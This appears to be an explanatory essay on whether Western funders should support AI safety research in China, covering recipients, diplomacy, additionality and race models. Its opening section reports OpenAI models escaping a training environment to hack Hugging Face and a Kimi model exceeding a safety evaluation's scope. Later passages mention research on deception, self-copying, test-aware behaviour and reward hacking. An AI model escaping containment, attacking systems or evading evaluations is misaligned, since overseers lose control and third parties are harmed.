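# Whether Western funders should support AI safety capacity in China

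## What funding AI safety work in China would mean

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Western funders, meaning foundations, individual donors and public research bodies in North America and Europe, pay for this work in their own countries. Whether they should also fund it in China is harder to settle. Chinese companies train some of the world's strongest models, so the safety of those models matters well beyond China, but China is also the main rival of the United States in AI.

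Some AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others work on alignment, which means getting a model to follow the intentions of the people who build and use it, or on interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. Others try to make models resist misuse, so that a user cannot get their help with a cyberattack, for example. Fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, motivates much of this work. There were some early warnings in the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later acted outside the intended scope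 of a safety evaluation, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

A country has AI safety capacity when it has the people, skills, institutions, computing access and steady pay to produce safety research and put it to use. It can have some of these and lack others. A doctoral student trained in interpretability still needs chips to run experiments on and, after graduation, an employer who wants the work done. Money can supply most of this, but US restrictions complicate access to computing in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Washington had curtailed Chinese use of chips rented abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

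The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", including political security, so a Chinese programme for AI *anquan* may concern loss of control over models, leaked data or forbidden political speech. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms. The country's AI governance framework 2.0, from 2025, is closer to what Western researchers mean by safety, because it acknowledges the risks of losing human control and of models being misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both examples come from *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser in the effective altruism movement, which covers careers and coordination but not grants.

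### Chinese developers and possible recipients

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Notable Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Tencent (Hunyuan), Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), a startup that came out of Tsinghua University. According to 80,000 Hours, most of these companies have done at least some work relevant to safety. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department in 2026.

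The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. Many are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and nobody can recall them after release. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them in its own defence, so its staff used an open model from China. Because the gap is only months and the models are widely used, what Chinese developers do about safety has consequences abroad, and so does anything that makes their models better. However, a safety method changes little until a developer adopts it, which means using it in training, testing or releasing its models. A grant that pays for the research does not guarantee adoption.

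University groups are the obvious candidates for funding in China. Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab publishes safety research on frontier systems, often with ideas close to those of Western organisations. Tsinghua and Fudan universities have centres that study AI policy and international security. However, 80,000 Hours notes that the university departments and think tanks that study AI governance are typically state-backed and may deal directly with particular ministries.

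The state-backed laboratories are larger. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory publishes on the safety of frontier systems, and the Beijing Academy of AI, founded in late 2018, has used its conferences to promote international coordination on safety. A funder considering these laboratories has to ask about additionality, the share of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. If a laboratory would have run the project anyway with government money, a Western grant frees some of that money for other projects of the laboratory's choosing.

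China has few independent AI safety organisations, and English-language readers are most likely to encounter Concordia AI. GovAI's profile of its founder and chief executive, *Brian Tse*, describes Concordia AI as a social enterprise for AI safety and governance, with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It was operating by 2023. Its independence is a matter of degree, since Tse also advises the World AI Conference, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and serves as an AI expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Those posts give Tse access that a foreign foundation could not buy, though a sceptic would add that they also give Tse reasons to stay on good terms with the authorities. Concordia AI publishes model evaluations and a newsletter, AI Safety in China, which in October 2026 covered topics including ByteDance's new department and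 DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in the measure used to score it in training). Outsiders therefore get some of their information about Chinese safety work from a possible recipient of their funding. Concordia AI could also serve as an intermediary, passing a funder's money to researchers in China or running a programme for them.

The last group is students and fellows abroad. A funder can pay for a Chinese researcher's doctorate in Toronto or fellowship in London without sending anything to China. In practice, there are obstacles both to going abroad and to returning. Since September 2020, the United Kingdom has required security vetting of Chinese students seeking postgraduate degrees in AI, and American authorities have examined Chinese researchers' backgrounds more closely. For those who return, more than six months of study abroad can rule out some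 Chinese public-sector jobs, such as posts in the police.

### Four different acts

Four acts pass for "working with China on AI safety", and only one of them is a grant to China.

Talks are the most familiar option. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, and talks between scholars and retired officials who speak only for themselves Track 2. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Talks require patience and travel money but no research budget. Researchers on both sides can also write papers together while keeping their own employers and salaries, which lets them share knowledge without necessarily moving money across the border. Paying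 for work inside China is the disputed option. It could mean funding a salary at Peking University, a computing budget in Shanghai or an organisation in Beijing. Paying for China-related work elsewhere includes funding translation, think-tank research on Chinese policy and fellowships at Western universities.

The last two can be hard to separate. A grant to Concordia AI's Singapore office may pay for work that staff do in Beijing, and a fellow trained in London may go home and join Alibaba. The distinction still matters, because an argument for one act is not necessarily an argument for another. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, favours a narrow dialogue with Beijing combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wants the United States to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced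 chips. He also wrote that "global pacing", meaning a slower and safer advance of the technology everywhere, "will require cooperation with China" (quoted in ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Neither position implies a view on paying Chinese researchers.

### How the question arose

People around effective altruism took an early interest in China and were wary from the start of doing damage there. 80,000 Hours published its first guide to China-related careers in 2018. Its later guide estimates that in 2021 only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance, which is an argument for more people to join them. It also warns that the median person in this field will probably have little impact, and that someone who acts alone on a mistaken judgement can harm everyone else's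 work. Funders face much the same risk, because if the first well-known grant goes badly, later funders and their grantees will also be viewed with suspicion.

In 2023 a Chinese contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI, was much blunter, writing in *AI Safety in China* that AI safety was "almost nonexistent in China". The contributor guessed that 10 to 20 people worked in the field, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. Nearly all the rest was field-building (recruiting people and introducing them to the subject), which the contributor said had not worked. The contributor called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself rather than any one part of the movement. The contributor also complained that the movement's organisations wanted to hire only people who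 would never work on making AI more capable, a condition that Chinese researchers found repugnant.

The proposed remedy was to pay researchers above the going rate for open-ended work in an area that outsiders can recognise as serious, such as interpretability, and let them tell their friends. The contributor estimated that top Chinese graduates in machine learning started at more than $100,000 a year, while competent ones with skills that a Western employer would want cost from about $30,000. In the comments on the post, the contributor gave two reasons for such grants: they would build a community able to sway elite opinion and eventually policy, and they would advance alignment generally. The first reason seemed more important and more urgent.

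This account is limited evidence because it was one person's impression, not a survey. That person had worked only in smaller companies and described having a single semester of graduate study. Readers objected at the time. One attributed the lack of activity almost entirely to the language barrier and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones. The headcount is certainly out of date now that large laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing publish on safety. The diagnosis that a field needs paid jobs before it needs slogans is still useful, and this is one of the few sources to address grants directly.

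American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and later that year the two countries agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. A two-year freeze followed, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

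Part of the push came from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company released only to a limited group. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated the model as American hype, then began to worry that US firms could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This account suggests that Beijing's interest in safety is real but mainly about cyber defence.

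In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, spoke of keeping AI always under human control. The three-day summit ended with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, but no major breakthroughs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the administration's own term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 10 November Bessent was describing a dialogue in Shenzhen in which the two sides would share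 testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

None of the announced terms provides money for researchers, but they may create work for them. Two governments that intend to compare ways of testing models each need people who know how to test them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre, who thinks a sweeping framework is "unrealistic", had already listed technical exchanges on safety evaluation among the narrow steps worth trying.

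### Arguments and objections

Only the LessWrong contributor, among the people below, wrote about grants to China. The others wrote about talks, careers or competition, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a funder.

On the side of funding:

- A modest sum could add a lot, the LessWrong contributor argued, because the field was tiny and able researchers would join it for good pay.
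- Safety is a global public good, something whose benefits reach all countries and are not used up when one country benefits, and 80,000 Hours argues that each country therefore has too little reason to pay for it alone.
- Researchers in China can reach Chinese companies and officials whom foreigners cannot, a hope that rests on there being a willing audience, as Tse, in *Op-Ed*, maintains there is.

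Against it:

- The work could strengthen a rival, either because it is dual-use research, which serves safety and can also make AI more capable or more harmful, or through risk compensation, in which developers take more risks because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous; Bessent, who wants American laboratories to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models, speaks for the wider worry.
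- Politicians in either capital could treat the grants as foreign interference or as help to an adversary, and the state-run Global Times has shown how such an attack might sound in Beijing by calling Amodei's proposals on AI safety a "Cold War playbook".
- The Chinese state could bend the work to its own priorities, a fear that draws support from McGuire's view that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

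## Who pays for safety research in China now

AI safety research in China has grown far beyond the tiny field that the LessWrong contributor described in 2023. Concordia AI's annual report on Chinese safety work, released in July 2026, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before May 2024, so monthly output has almost quadrupled in two years. Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups in the earlier edition and 28 in the later one.

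This growth weakens the simplest argument for foreign money, that hardly anyone in China does safety research. A funder now has to find out who already pays for that research and which parts of it still lack funding.

### Where the papers come from

Universities house 20 of the 28 key groups. The other eight are not necessarily independent, since they could include state laboratories or company research teams. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

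The subjects are close to those of Western research. The 2024 edition mentions work on unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge), on misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" in language models. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes more recent papers in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). One paper examines whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Another introduces a benchmark for deception in realistic situations, and a third tries to locate the internal circuits that make a model behave safely. Labenz found near one-to-one counterparts to these papers in the West. Chinese researchers are therefore doing the kind of work that Western funders pay for at home, but their funding comes mostly from other sources.

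Labenz asked AI models how many safety papers the United States and other English-speaking countries produce each month, and the answers ranged from about 50 to a few hundred. The range is so wide that China's output could be about equal or several times smaller.

Concordia AI's own numbers are better but also have limits. They compare single months, which can distort the trend because researchers tend to post papers in bursts before conference deadlines. They also depend on how Concordia AI defines "frontier AI safety". As the subject becomes respectable, some researchers will relabel reliability or security work they would have done anyway, raising the count without any new effort. Concordia AI also has conflicting interests in the results, since growth makes its work look successful but makes the field look less in need of help.

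More importantly for a funder, a paper count does not measure money or jobs. One professor with a dozen students can publish more papers than a team of full-time staff, and the students may all go into product development when they graduate. A count also leaves out safety work that does not produce a paper. Concordia AI's risk monitor, for example, scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety across five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The monitor requires staff and computing access every quarter but adds few or no papers to the count.

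### State and company money

The Chinese state funds safety research mainly by funding the institutions that do it. Several countries have set up national AI safety institutes to test models and advise their governments. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as a network of existing centres. Its address is at Tsinghua University, which also provides many of its leading staff. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. A network like this can improve coordination without adding researchers, so its existence is weak evidence of new spending.

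Beijing has a more specialised body, the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment. (Superalignment is the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them.) The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the laboratory, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University are its founding partners. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, its aims include oversight and risk control for frontier models and superintelligence, with demonstrations on frontier models. The university's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* reports that the city presented the laboratory at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, as part of a larger "matrix" of AI safety governance bodies. The state has therefore already started the kind of laboratory for controlling superintelligence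 that a Western funder might want to start in China.

Local governments pay for more practical work. In June 2026, Shenzhen's Longgang district opened a testing centre for AI and robotics and a second centre that responds to security incidents, according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang opens 2 hubs to secure AI, robotics Industry* (2026). The testing centre serves local companies, and the district describes both centres as support for its robotics industry. This work is useful, but a grant-maker worried about loss of control should not count it as spending on that problem.

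Companies are the other domestic source. Labenz concluded that universities produce most of the research, companies produce considerably less, and the two collaborate on some projects. Labenz also got the impression from conversations that big established firms such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent were more inclined than startups to do safety work, perhaps because they have more to lose and can afford it. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who gave this impression or how many people did.

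### Why independent researchers have little

Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who works on China, AI and biosecurity, argued in ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes's report on the essay, he blames limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time roles. On this account, nonprofit rules and the structure of funding favour work inside established institutions, while companies that sell safety services can do only what their customers will pay for.

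Corvino knows the subject well, having studied at Peking University and worked as a policy analyst at ChinaTalk. But "basically no money" is Corvino's judgement, and nobody has published a figure for what independent groups in China receive. Its best support is that Labenz separately reached a similar view. Labenz says that people with an unpopular idea in the United States need to persuade only one wealthy patron, and that the whole American AI safety community started this way. Chinese nonprofits face a more demanding approval process and mostly provide services that everyone already agrees are good. Chinese donors seemed just as conventional to Labenz.

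National statistics on giving are consistent with this description but do not prove it. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimated in *Giving China 2024* that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Companies gave 115.6 billion yuan (about 77 per cent) and individuals 33.9 billion (about 22 per cent). Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion), a little under a tenth of the total.

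That is a lot of money for science, but the research category covers every field and has no separate line for AI safety. If $5 million had gone to AI safety, it would have been about a quarter of one per cent of the category, too little to notice in the published totals. The figures are also for 2023, when by Labenz's account Chinese researchers were publishing only a couple of safety papers a month. The figures do show that companies supply most of the money. A company is less likely than an eccentric individual to back a cause that its customers, shareholders and regulators find strange, and an AI company that funded safety research would often be paying people to examine its own products.

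Chinese donors give to AI, though usually through a well-known university. In December 2025, the Sophie and Sean Foundation, established by Yang Qiumei, gave an initial HK$20 million (about $2.6 million) for an endowed professorship and scholarships at four universities, with a focus on AI research, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK 2025). CUHK describes the gift as a response to the country's call to lead in education, science and technology. The gift is not specifically for safety, but it shows how safety could attract domestic donors if they came to see it as a national scientific priority.

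China's Overseas NGO Law restricts how foreign donors can fund work in the country. A foreign nonprofit must either register a representative office or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, which must receive the funds in its own bank account and record them separately. The law therefore favours recipients backed by an established institution. Domestic charities also face constraints, including a 2023 amendment to the Charity Law on upholding Party leadership.

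### The hub at Tsinghua

A new centre in Beijing complicates this account. In mid-July 2026, a few days before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University's College of AI. The university listed the launch ceremony and an international symposium on AI safety in its Chinese-language news on 21 July. The hub is called 清智人工智能安全枢纽, roughly "Qingzhi AI Safety Hub". Labenz could find no English coverage of it.

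The hub has a founding board of five, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua. Several speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, shared workplaces where safety researchers from different organisations exchange ideas, as models for what they wanted to build. The Beijing hub plans to host researchers from abroad for residencies and to pay for its students to visit hubs in other countries. If it does so, Chinese money will support researchers in the West, the reverse of the arrangement that Western funders have been debating.

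The source of the money is unclear. The organisers told Labenz that it came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz guessed that it was "kind of philanthropic", but neither statement identifies a donor. The host, Tsinghua University's College of AI, invites donations from social organisations, enterprises and individuals on a page titled *Social Donation*, but the page does not mention the hub. The donor could be a technology company, a rich alumnus or a foreign foundation.

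If the hub's donors are Chinese, domestic philanthropy has begun to pay for the kind of field-building that Westerners thought only they would fund, and the case for foreign money is weaker than it was in 2023. If a foreign foundation is paying for it, the hub would be a rare working example of the kind of grant in dispute. Either way, the money has gone to a project inside one of China's most prestigious universities, so the hub does little to contradict Corvino's point about researchers who lack such an institution.

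### The record of Western grants

Few Western grants to safety researchers in China are publicly documented, and there is no reliable total. Such grants would most likely come from large private funders of AI safety, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

China-focused work done outside China is easier to find. ChinaTalk, the outlet that published Corvino's essay, has asked for charitable support on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants. In its proposal, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, ChinaTalk offers to explain China's AI development, its governance and its relations with the United States to policymakers, technologists and the general public. The Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship, which supports reporters who cover AI, placed Corvino at ChinaTalk, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Nick Corvino*.

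The public record may be thin because there have been few grants, because funders and recipients have kept quiet about them, or because the money went through an intermediary and appears in the accounts under another name. In each case, a new funder can learn very little from earlier grants, such as how many of the researchers stayed in the field or how many of their methods a developer adopted.

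The thin record also makes it hard to credit Western grants with the rise from 15 papers a month to 57. Western research probably did contribute, through publication. At the Tsinghua launch, Chinese researchers' slides showed the logos of Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute as prior work and inspiration. All four are Western organisations that test AI models or study their risks, and they publish much of their work. Their funders gave Chinese researchers something to build on without sending money to China. A grant to China has to do better than spending the same sum on good research at home and publishing it.

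### How much of a grant is new work

Suppose a Western funder gives $500,000 to a university group in China for safety research. The group had already planned to spend $200,000 of its own money on that research, but it moves that money to something else once the grant arrives. The grant therefore adds only $300,000 of safety research.

In general, if G is the grant and D is the recipient's own money that leaves safety work because of it, the new safety work is G − D. Additionality, as a share of the grant, is then

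(G − D) / G = 1 − D/G.

Of the $500,000, 60 per cent ($300,000) paid for new safety work, so each dollar of that work cost the funder about $1.67. At salaries a LessWrong contributor estimated in 2023, $300,000 would pay a top machine learning graduate for three years, or a competent researcher at the lower end of the pay range for ten, before computing and overheads. The full $500,000 would have paid for five years or more than sixteen, respectively.

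This happens because money is fungible, and strict grant conditions do not prevent it. Even if the contract requires every dollar to go to interpretability and an auditor confirms that it did, the group can move its own $200,000 to another project. The separate accounts that the Overseas NGO Law requires have the same limitation, because they track only the foreign money and not the rest of the Chinese partner's budget. To estimate D, a funder would need to know what the group had planned before it heard of the grant, for instance from an earlier budget or a rejected application to a domestic fund.

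Where the displaced money goes also matters. If the group moves it to a different safety project, the money stays in safety work and D is zero. If the group spends it on making models more capable, the Western funder has in effect paid for that, regardless of the contract's terms.

Sometimes a grant draws in other money. If the $500,000 led the university to spend $100,000 more of its own money on students and equipment for safety research, D would be −$100,000 and additionality would be 120 per cent. Supporters of field-building hope for this effect, since a grant from a respected foreign funder can persuade a dean that a subject is worth backing. In China, however, a foreign funder's involvement could also discourage the dean from backing it.

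The formula does not account for time. If a university group would have received state money for the same project two years later, the grant only made the work happen sooner. Two years can be valuable when models are improving this fast, but the funder should count only the two-year head start as the benefit, not the whole project. Many university projects would probably have been funded later anyway, since the field's output has nearly quadrupled in two years.

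### Universities and independent groups compared

State money makes university groups easier to fund, but a grant to them is likely to add less because much of their work would happen anyway. They have salaried staff, a supply of students and a legal identity that a foreign nonprofit can work with, and their research can continue after the grant ends. A grant could still add a lot if it paid for something the group's other funders refuse to cover, such as a permanent engineer, a stay abroad or a line of research that is hard to publish.

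The shortage in Chinese AI safety research seems to be greater in jobs and organisations than in topics. Even on the more speculative subject of AI systems that escape human control, Chinese academics have published on models that copy themselves, deceive their users and fake good behaviour under testing. They avoid the American style of discussing these risks more than the subject itself. In one of Labenz's conversations, a professor who had published a lot on AI safety was surprised to hear that Americans discuss their estimates of the probability of catastrophe over lunch. The professor also said that colleagues did not really read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about superintelligence, because it was too political.

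With an independent group, D is close to zero because the group has hardly any other money to move. A salary for someone who would otherwise have to take an engineering job at an AI company is about as additional as a grant can be. But there are few such groups, and a small one may lack the partner or permissions it needs to take foreign money at all. Suppose an independent group would spend the whole $500,000 on new work, but has an even chance of closing before it spends anything, with the money lost. The expected amount of new work is $250,000, less than the $300,000 from the university group. The numbers are invented, but in this example a funder who looked only at additionality would choose the wrong recipient.

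Corvino and Labenz agree that independent safety work is scarce in China, and both mention money and rules as causes. How much a foreign grant could do depends on which matters more. If the main obstacle is money, funding a few salaries could create new organisations, much as a handful of donors did in the United States. If the main obstacle is rules, more money will mostly go to universities that already have permission to do the work, and more of it will pay for research that would have happened anyway. The Tsinghua hub suggests that projects in China can use unconventional funding when a powerful institution hosts them, but it is one case, and its donors are unknown. A funder could learn more by asking the hub and similar groups how many good applicants they turned away last year, and whether lack of money was the reason.

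## Whether safety research benefits everyone

Even if every dollar of a grant pays for new safety work in China, a Western donor needs a reason to think that people outside China will benefit. The usual reason is that safety research is a global public good, because anyone can copy a published finding at almost no cost. If a group in Shanghai works out how to catch a model that deceives its testers, a company in Seattle can use the method as soon as its engineers have read the paper, and the Shanghai group loses nothing.

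The harm from unsafe AI also crosses borders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they built them, and that the damage may occur there too. A virus designed with a Chinese model's help, for example, would spread beyond China.

Because the benefits of safety research are shared, each country has a reason to pay too little for it. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and prevents an expected $30 million of harm, of which $8 million would have fallen on the United States, $8 million on China and $14 million on everyone else. Neither government would gain by paying for it alone, although the world would be $20 million better off. If the two split the cost, each pays $5 million and avoids $8 million of harm, but each would gain more if the other paid for everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum*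 (2025) describes this free-rider problem. The problem is worst for exploratory research, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because most of the costs come at the start and competitors can use the results.

Not everyone who accepts this argument concludes that foundations should make grants across borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that safety "may be underfunded by default" and proposed an international project to which many countries would contribute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, holds that all nations and companies have an interest in collaborating on "certain safety research", even with competitors. Its examples include risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some ways of verifying what others are doing.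 This case for collaboration leaves open who should fund whom.

The public-good argument is also stronger for some safety work than for others. Developers already have a reason to make models follow instructions, since customers will not pay for a model that doesn't. They have much less reason to pay for safety when the harm would fall on third parties or could not be traced back to their model. A funder who relies on this argument should therefore favour work on catastrophic misuse and loss of control over work that makes a better product.

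### Best effort and weakest effort

Calling something a public good does not tell a funder where to spend. For that it helps to know how separate efforts combine. Economists used to assume that they simply add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the efforts of the members of a group, the amount of the good that everyone enjoys may be:

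- the total effort, x₁ + x₂ + …, as when many people pick up litter in a park;
- the weakest effort, min(x₁, x₂, …), as when each family maintains one stretch of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point;
- the best effort, max(x₁, x₂, …), as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone uses the best one.

Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in contributions is largest for best-effort goods and smallest for weakest-effort ones. A family that neglects its stretch of the wall floods its own house, so it cannot rely on its neighbours' work. In the vaccine case, every laboratory but one could stop work and still get the vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

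A published safety method is close to a best-effort good. Once one group has a reliable way to detect deception in a model, ten worse ways add little. Searching for flaws is closer to a total-effort good, because each new team of testers tends to find some that the others missed. Adoption of a method by developers is a weakest-effort good. If every frontier developer but one trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons, people who want that help will go to the remaining one.

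For a best-effort good, a funder should back the team most likely to succeed, wherever it works, so this gives no special reason to fund work in China. For a weakest-effort good, a funder should help whoever is furthest behind. Hirshleifer's result about such goods is less reassuring here, because it depends on each family fearing the flood and being able to afford the stones for its stretch of wall. A developer that does not take catastrophic risk seriously, or has nobody who knows how to reduce it, can limit everyone's safety, and the others may gain by paying for its share of the work. If Chinese developers are in that position, Western funders have a selfish reason to help them.

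### How much the weaker link matters

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that over some period Western developers have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese developers a 10 per cent chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither happens is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, so the total risk is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

| What changes | Western risk | Chinese risk | Total risk |
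|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Western risk falls by a fifth | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Chinese risk falls by a fifth | 5% | 8% | 12.6% |
| Both fall by a fifth | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |
| Western risk falls by a fifth, Chinese by a tenth | 4% | 9% | 12.6% |

Cutting the Chinese risk by a fifth removes 1.9 percentage points of total risk, about twice as much as the same cut in the West. Western developers would have to cut their risk by 42 per cent to match it. A funder should therefore prefer the work in China unless cutting risk by a fifth costs more than about twice as much there as in the West.

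The case for spending in China rather than the West assumes that Chinese AI poses the larger risk, but nobody has measured either risk. If the Western risk is larger, the money would be better spent in the West. The strongest models are American, which suggests a larger Western risk. But China has released many open-weight models, and nobody can recall them if a dangerous flaw is found.

The total risk also depends on whether the two risks are independent. Western and Chinese developers use similar methods, and a flaw in those methods could cause failures in both places. In the extreme case, which is Hirshleifer's weakest-effort case in its pure form, Western developers would cause a catastrophe only in circumstances where Chinese developers would cause one too. The total risk would then equal the Chinese risk of 10 per cent. Cutting the Western risk would not reduce the total, while cutting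 the Chinese risk by a fifth would reduce it to 8 per cent.

### When safer methods lead to more risk-taking

All these figures assume that developers carry on as before once their work becomes safer. If they take more risks instead, this risk compensation could cancel the gain. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which largely cancelled the benefit. Risk compensation is the main theoretical objection to the public-good argument, and it applies to safety research everywhere, including in California. The formal models of it cover developers and states in a race, but none includes a foreign funder.

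*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

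Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. However, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

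or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues do not directly model safety methods that slow teams down less, but their model can easily include them. If a new method halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ, and the two hostile teams' chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. Armstrong and colleagues also find that risk always falls when skimping on precautions brings less of an advantage. This favours safety research, but it depends partly on the assumption that the prize is fixed, so a team cannot use better safety to build a more powerful system and earn more from it.

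In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), developers choose how much safety to trade for performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the model with a curve showing the greatest safety a developer can reach at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve. A developer can then keep its performance the same and become safer, or give up some of that added safety for a stronger system. If its rivals choose the stronger system, it has a reason to do the same, and competition can wipe out the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

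In this model, a breakthrough that makes safety easier to achieve can even increase total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation thinks this combination is very unlikely in practice. More plausibly, small safety improvements leave risk unchanged and large ones reduce it. Once developers reach the highest performance they can practically achieve, they can no longer trade safety for speed, so any further safety improvement reduces risk.

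A developer can overcompensate even without a rival, as *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows. In the post's basic model, a laboratory chooses how capable to make its AI (C), given the amount of safety work that others have done (S). The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the laboratory and survival is worth C + k, so k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The laboratory does best by choosing C = S − k, which gives a survival chance of

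e^(−(1 − k/S)).

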